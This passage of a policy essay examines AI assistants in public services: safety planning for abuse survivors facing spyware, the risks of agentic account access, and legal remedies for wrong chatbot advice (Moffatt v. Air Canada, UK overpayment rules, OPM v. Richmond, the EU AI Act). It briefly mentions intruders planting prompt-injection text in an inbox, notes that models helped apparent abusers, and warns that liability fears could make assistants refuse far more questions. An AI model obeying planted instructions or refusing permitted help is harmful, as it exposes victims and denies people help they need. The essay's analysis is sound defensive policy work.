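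Once a woman whose abuser has put spyware on her phone can talk safely, the assistant needs to know what she shares with him, what changes he would notice, how he might react, and whether she wants evidence for the police or a court. This begins *safety planning*, which means working out how an abuser may respond to each step and preparing for that response before taking the step. She may decide to leave the spyware on her phone for another week and use a library computer to arrange a place to stay. Leaving it there could prevent an assault, although it would be very bad advice if the spyware were a stranger's.

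A language model shouldn't be the only one helping her make this plan. The assistant should offer to connect her with a trained domestic abuse advocate as soon as she says the intruder might be a partner, and before it explains any step he would notice. She should be free to refuse. If she accepts, the assistant must ask when and how the advocate can safely contact her, because an unexpected call to a phone he monitors could reveal that she is seeking help.

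Some people will answer "no" because they are afraid or haven't recognised the abuse. The instruction to sign out all devices should therefore always include a short warning, such as "Anyone using your account will notice this. If that could be a partner or relative, get advice first." Prakash and colleagues suspect that warnings tied to the question would work better than a general banner, but haven't tested this.

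The person asking may also be the abuser. All four models helped with some of the questions that seemed to come from abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two-thirds of them. A man who says his wife is spying on him could be telling the truth or looking for a way into her phone. The assistant can't tell which, so it should help people secure only their own accounts and devices and never explain how to get into someone else's.

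### What an agentic assistant should not do

The victim should make these changes by signing in on the provider's own page, where the assistant can't see what she types. An assistant that could sign in and make them itself would spare a frightened person a lot of work, but it would need her password or a login code, which are what attackers ask for. A common trick is to enter her email address on a login page, which makes the provider text her a code, and then ring her and ask for it. The rule against asking fraud victims for security codes should therefore apply here too.

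Giving an assistant remote access to a victim's device is especially risky. An assistant that controls the screen can reach the victim's bank, photos and every account that is signed in, so a single mistake could affect all of them. Prompt injection is a particular danger because the intruder may have planted text in the inbox for the assistant to read. Fraudsters who pose as technical support ask for the same kind of access. In an abusive home, the abuser may be watching the device while the assistant works on it.

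Automatic clean-up can destroy evidence. Deleting a forwarding rule erases the record of which address received a victim's mail, so she should take a screenshot first if it is safe to keep one. Wiping a phone can erase proof that her partner installed spyware and alert him that she found it. A department should therefore not give its assistant a single command to "secure everything".

The assistant could still act within the department's own systems by temporarily blocking changes to the bank details in the warehouse worker's benefits record. This would stop an intruder from redirecting her payments, and staff can easily remove the block. But a controlling partner with her login could request the same block to stop her from moving her benefits to an account of her own. An official should therefore speak to her privately before deciding whether to keep the block, and the department shouldn't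 send the confirmation to the hacked address.

### The case for automated help

Despite the risks of answering these questions, an assistant that refuses and gives a phone number may leave the person without help, because specialist help is scarce. Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that help survivors with technology-facilitated abuse, in New York, Seattle and Madison. They also cite research showing that domestic abuse advocates often struggle with the technical side. A letting agency with six computers probably has no security staff, and its usual technician may not answer on a Friday evening.

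People who get no answer will look elsewhere. Earlier research found that search results and forums often give survivors incomplete, inaccurate or unsafe advice, and search engines now also include AI-generated answers. An assistant should therefore be compared with what people would otherwise find, but Prakash and colleagues didn't test that. Many of the survivors' comments described the chatbots' answers as useful, so refusing to answer at all would also take away help that some people value.

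The case for automated help is strong for an ordinary hacked account, because the steps are well known and a department can check them in advance. The same is true of the first steps after a ransomware attack, such as disconnecting the computers but leaving them switched on. In domestic abuse cases, it may be better to give the assistant to the survivor's advocate than to the survivor. The advocate could ask it which changes a partner would notice and how to preserve a particular kind of evidence, then fit the answers into the safety plan. She would probably notice if an answer left out a warning about violence, but she might not know that a VPN does nothing against spyware, so a technical specialist would still have to check the material the assistant uses.

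## Correcting mistakes and deciding who is responsible

Even when specialists check an assistant's material in advance, some mistakes will reach the public. Suppose a future assistant can submit benefit claims, and the warehouse worker tells it that she has £8,000 in one account and £10,000 in another. It enters only the £8,000. She approves the form without noticing the omission, and the department pays her Universal Credit although her £18,000 in savings is above the limit. The same fault affects everyone who lists more than one account.

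### How an error comes to light

Complaints cost the department little to collect, but they would rarely reveal mistaken payments, because people have no reason to complain about money they believe is theirs. Someone who is wrongly refused money is more likely to complain, so a department that relies on complaints will mostly hear about mistaken refusals.

Officials can also compare a sample of conversations with the resulting forms. This would expose the missing £10,000, which an official could not detect from the form alone.

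Automatic monitoring is faster. If 30% of claimants normally report a second account and the share drops to 5% the day after a model update, software can raise an alarm that evening. But if the fault has been there since launch, there will be no drop for the software to detect.

Reviews and monitoring need logs, which many public bodies may not have. Schmitz and colleagues found that few of the German organisations they interviewed had logging rules specific to AI. They also warn that many public bodies still run old systems with some manual steps. If a clerk retypes the assistant's form into an older system, the log will not cover what happens after that.

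### Reversing the action and finding everyone affected

The department should first disable the assistant's ability to submit claims, so that the fault stops spreading while people can still ask questions. It can then correct the records, but restoring old values could erase a correct entry if, for example, the warehouse worker has since reported a new balance. The record should also keep the wrong figure, marked as wrong, so that an official can later see why the department paid her.

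Other organisations may have used the figure too. For example, her council may have reduced her council tax because she received Universal Credit. If the department stops her payments suddenly, she may miss her rent. An official should speak to her first and check whether she could have had Jobseeker's Allowance all along.

Finding the other people affected is harder for wrong answers than for wrong forms. A language model words its replies differently each time, so a search for one false sentence would miss most of the wrong answers. Searching by cause works better, for example by finding every conversation in which the model received a particular outdated page. This search also returns people who got a correct answer from the same page, so someone has to remove them from the list to avoid alarming them needlessly.

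Each person affected needs to know what the assistant got wrong, what the correct answer is, and whether they have a deadline to meet. The department should also publish the fault, its dates, the number of people affected and the remedy, because some people will have used the assistant without giving their names and can't be contacted directly. American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, but people can't find out from a list of systems that they got a wrong answer.

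### Logs and promises of privacy

| What the log holds | What the department can do with it |
|---|---|
| The conversation | Confirm that she reported both accounts |
| The pages the model received, as they stood that day | Find others who got an answer from an outdated page |
| The version of the model and its instructions | Trace a fault to an update |
| Each tool call, with the record before and after | Undo one change without disturbing later ones |
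| The confirmation screen and her response | Establish what she approved |
| A way to contact her | Tell her about the mistake |

America.gov's promise not to keep people's messages rules out much of this, and according to Engadget the site doesn't require an account either. That protects people who ask about debts, illness or immigration, some of whom might not ask otherwise. But if the government corrects the chatbot's outdated answer about hepatitis B vaccination, it can't notify the parents who got that answer the week before.

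A service can reduce this conflict by keeping different logs for different uses. For general questions, it could store which pages and model version produced each answer, without the user's words or identity. It could then count the wrong answers and publish a correction, but it could not contact the people who received them. Before the assistant changes a record, it should tell the user that the service will keep a full log of the conversation.

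The service should keep the full log for as long as mistakes take to come to light. In the British overpayment case described below, the claimant learned of the error after 18 months, so a log kept for six months would not have helped her. The service should also offer people their own copy, unless someone who monitors their phone might find it. In the best-known dispute over a chatbot's advice, the customer had kept a screenshot.

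### A company that had to pay for its chatbot's advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline rejected the application.

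In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

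The airline had to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was damages for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement price, and the rest was interest and fees. In effect, the airline had to honour its chatbot's advice.

The case is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in an email to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might win on that point. The duty of care rested on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer, which a benefits department does not have with a claimant.

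### Repaying benefits after an official mistake in Britain

The warehouse worker would have to repay the Universal Credit even if the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) admitted that it made the mistake. Under DWP's staff guidance, *Overpayments*, any excess payment is recoverable, including one caused wholly by official error. The Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025) confirmed this for Universal Credit and New Style Jobseeker's Allowance, and held that claimants can appeal only against the amount.

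Other British benefits have gentler rules. Shaw (2026) explains in *Dealing with UC overpayments* that the department can recover Personal Independence Payment or Pension Credit only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something. Housing Benefit claimants keep an overpayment caused by official error if they didn't contribute to the error and couldn't reasonably have noticed the overpayment. The general power to recover Universal Credit dates from 2013 and, according to *Discretion in overpayment recovery*, followed the example of tax credits, which the ombudsman had condemned as "fundamentally unsuited" to the needs of low-income families. The stricter rule is therefore a policy choice that Parliament could change.

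An assistant also makes it less clear who made the mistake. MoneySavingExpert counts incorrect advice on filling in a form as official error. But the warehouse worker approved the form, so the department might decide that she gave false information negligently and add a £50 penalty. She can appeal against the penalty and use the log to show that she reported both accounts.

She may owe less than the department paid her. When someone has savings above the £16,000 limit and is overpaid for three months or more, the department assumes they would have spent some of those savings without the benefit. Suppose it overpays her by £500 a month. After three months it treats her £18,000 as £16,500, and after six as £15,000, which is below the limit. From then on, only part of each payment counts as overpaid.

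If she owes £3,000, the department can normally deduct up to £63.74 a month from a later Universal Credit award. That is the current maximum for a single person aged 25 or over, and at that rate she would take almost four years to repay the debt.

She can also ask the department to waive the debt, but it rarely agrees. Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) reports that the department recorded 337,000 official-error overpayments of Universal Credit in 2020/21 and waived about ten. The organisation represented K, a single mother who cared for two disabled sons. She had given the department all the details of her younger son's apprenticeship and repeatedly asked whether her award was right. Officials assured her that it was, but later demanded that she repay £8,623.20.

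The High Court ruled in 2023 that recovering the money would breach K's *legitimate expectation*, a principle under which courts can hold a public body to its clear assurances. The court could rule this way because the law allows the department to recover such debts but doesn't require it to. According to Shaw, a claimant needs to show that she explained her situation fully and accurately, that the department assured her the award was correct and kept overpaying, and that she relied on this to her detriment.

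An answer from GOV.UK Chat would probably not meet that test, because it explains general rules and gives no assurance about anyone's award. An assistant that opened the warehouse worker's record and told her "your payments are correct" would come much closer to meeting it. No court seems to have decided such a case. The Upper Tribunal held that K's argument belongs in judicial review rather than an ordinary benefits appeal. Judicial review is slower, and a claimant who loses may have to pay costs.

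### Wrong official advice in the United States

American law is stricter still. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the pension. The specialist told him the old rule, which Congress had changed four years earlier, and gave him an official form that also stated it. Richmond worked overtime, earned too much and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

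In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two. He had relied on *estoppel*, a principle that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person acted on. The majority held that estoppel couldn't apply to his claim because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where a law authorises them. If officials' mistakes could create a right to money, officials could in effect rewrite the rules that Congress had passed. Justice Stevens voted with the majority but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", since Congress had already set aside money for the pension programme.

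Richmond's form was correct when it was printed but wrong when he received it, like an outdated page that a chatbot retrieves. He had also asked the Navy instead of the agency that ran the pension, and an appeals board held this against him. People who use a single portal for the whole government could easily be in the same position, because they may not know which agency's rules they are asking about. The ruling still matters in practice. OPM, the federal personnel agency, has cited it, for example, in a dispute over stored annual leave.

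A customer can therefore have better protection than a citizen. Air Canada was free to charge Moffatt less, and the tribunal could make it pay for a misleading answer. A benefits agency generally can't pay more than the statute allows, and the American law that lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims for misrepresentation, the kind Moffatt won. Regulators can also protect customers directly, as Britain's did when it required banks to refund many fraud victims.

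### Ombudsmen and compensation schemes

In Britain, someone who can't appeal can still complain, first to the department and then to the Independent Case Examiner. According to Shaw, the Examiner upholds more than half of the complaints about the department. But a successful complaint doesn't necessarily cancel the debt. An MP can then refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation but not order it.

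The department can also make discretionary payments for poor administration, including for benefits that someone lost as a result. These matter most to a person who was told to wait and claimed too late, because she has no overpayment to waive. She would have to prove what the assistant told her, and the money could take months to arrive.

The US Congress can compensate individuals through private bills, and it has also passed a law that helps some people who receive wrong advice. Since 1989, if wrong information from a Social Security employee leads someone to delay a claim for certain benefits, the agency must treat the claim as made on the day of the wrong advice, or on the day the person became eligible if that came later. This is a good model for correcting AI assistants' mistakes because it restores what the person would have had and creates no new entitlement. However, the law refers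 to an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration, so it may not cover a chatbot, particularly one that another part of government runs.

### Duties to review, explain and disclose

Newer rules on AI could give people a way to challenge a mistake, but they mostly apply to systems that decide.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. The definition, quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, covers AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days to document that they test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them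 and offer appeals. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* says the appeal must include a human review. An agency that can't reduce the risks properly must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements if the agency publishes the waiver.

This would cover software that refuses a claim, and probably an assistant that changes a record that payments depend on. It doesn't fit an assistant that only advises as well, because if a wrong answer persuades someone not to claim, the agency has made no decision that they could appeal. But the quoted definition doesn't specify whose decisions count, so an agency could apply it to a chatbot that tells people with chest pain what to do.

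Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets rules for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules don't cover an answering assistant, and they probably don't cover one that submits the warehouse worker's claim, because the department has yet to decide the claim. If software then refused the claim automatically, she would have these rights. If an official approved the refusal, her rights would depend on whether the official's involvement was meaningful, and the experiments with caseworkers show that people often follow suggestions they should reject.

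The EU AI Act covers more of the advice that assistants give. Whether an assistant advises or acts, its provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also treats systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. Explaining the general rules doesn't make an assistant high-risk. An assistant that uses details of a person's savings and rent to tell her whether she qualifies is arguably evaluating her eligibility, even if an official decides later. However, the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks.

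Authorities that use high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months and ensure human oversight. People will also be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on the system and significantly affected them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including benefit systems, and to 2 August 2028 for others.

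### Whether a disclaimer is enough

GOV.UK Chat warns users to double-check its answers, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in Richmond's case supports relying on such warnings. The majority worried about endless disputes over what officials had supposedly said. It also feared that if the government had to pay for wrong advice, it would give less advice, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. A department that feared compensation claims could easily make its assistant refuse far more questions.

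These arguments are weaker for software than for staff. The Court had in mind hundreds of thousands of employees, whom no agency could make perfect. An assistant is one system, so a department can correct a fault for everybody at once, and having to pay for mistakes would give it a reason to act quickly. If the department keeps a log, that would also settle most disputes about what the assistant told someone.

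A warning also leaves the checking to people who may not know enough to do it, as with New York City's chatbot. The warehouse worker can't look up a benefit she has never heard of. A reminder to double-check also comes too late once an assistant has submitted a claim.

Making a department pay for every wrong answer would go too far, because someone could leave out half her savings, or rephrase a question until the assistant agreed with her, and then demand the money. The department could instead promise only that it won't recover an overpayment its assistant caused, as long as the claimant gave accurate information and couldn't reasonably have noticed the error. Housing Benefit already has a similar rule, and the department could probably adopt one for Universal Credit by changing its waiver policy. Treating the day of the wrong advice as the date of the claim, as Congress did for Social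 Security, would probably need a change in the law.

Specific warnings would still be useful alongside such a commitment. The warehouse worker would know what to ask next after reading "I haven't checked whether you can get Jobseeker's Allowance", but not after reading "AI can make mistakes".
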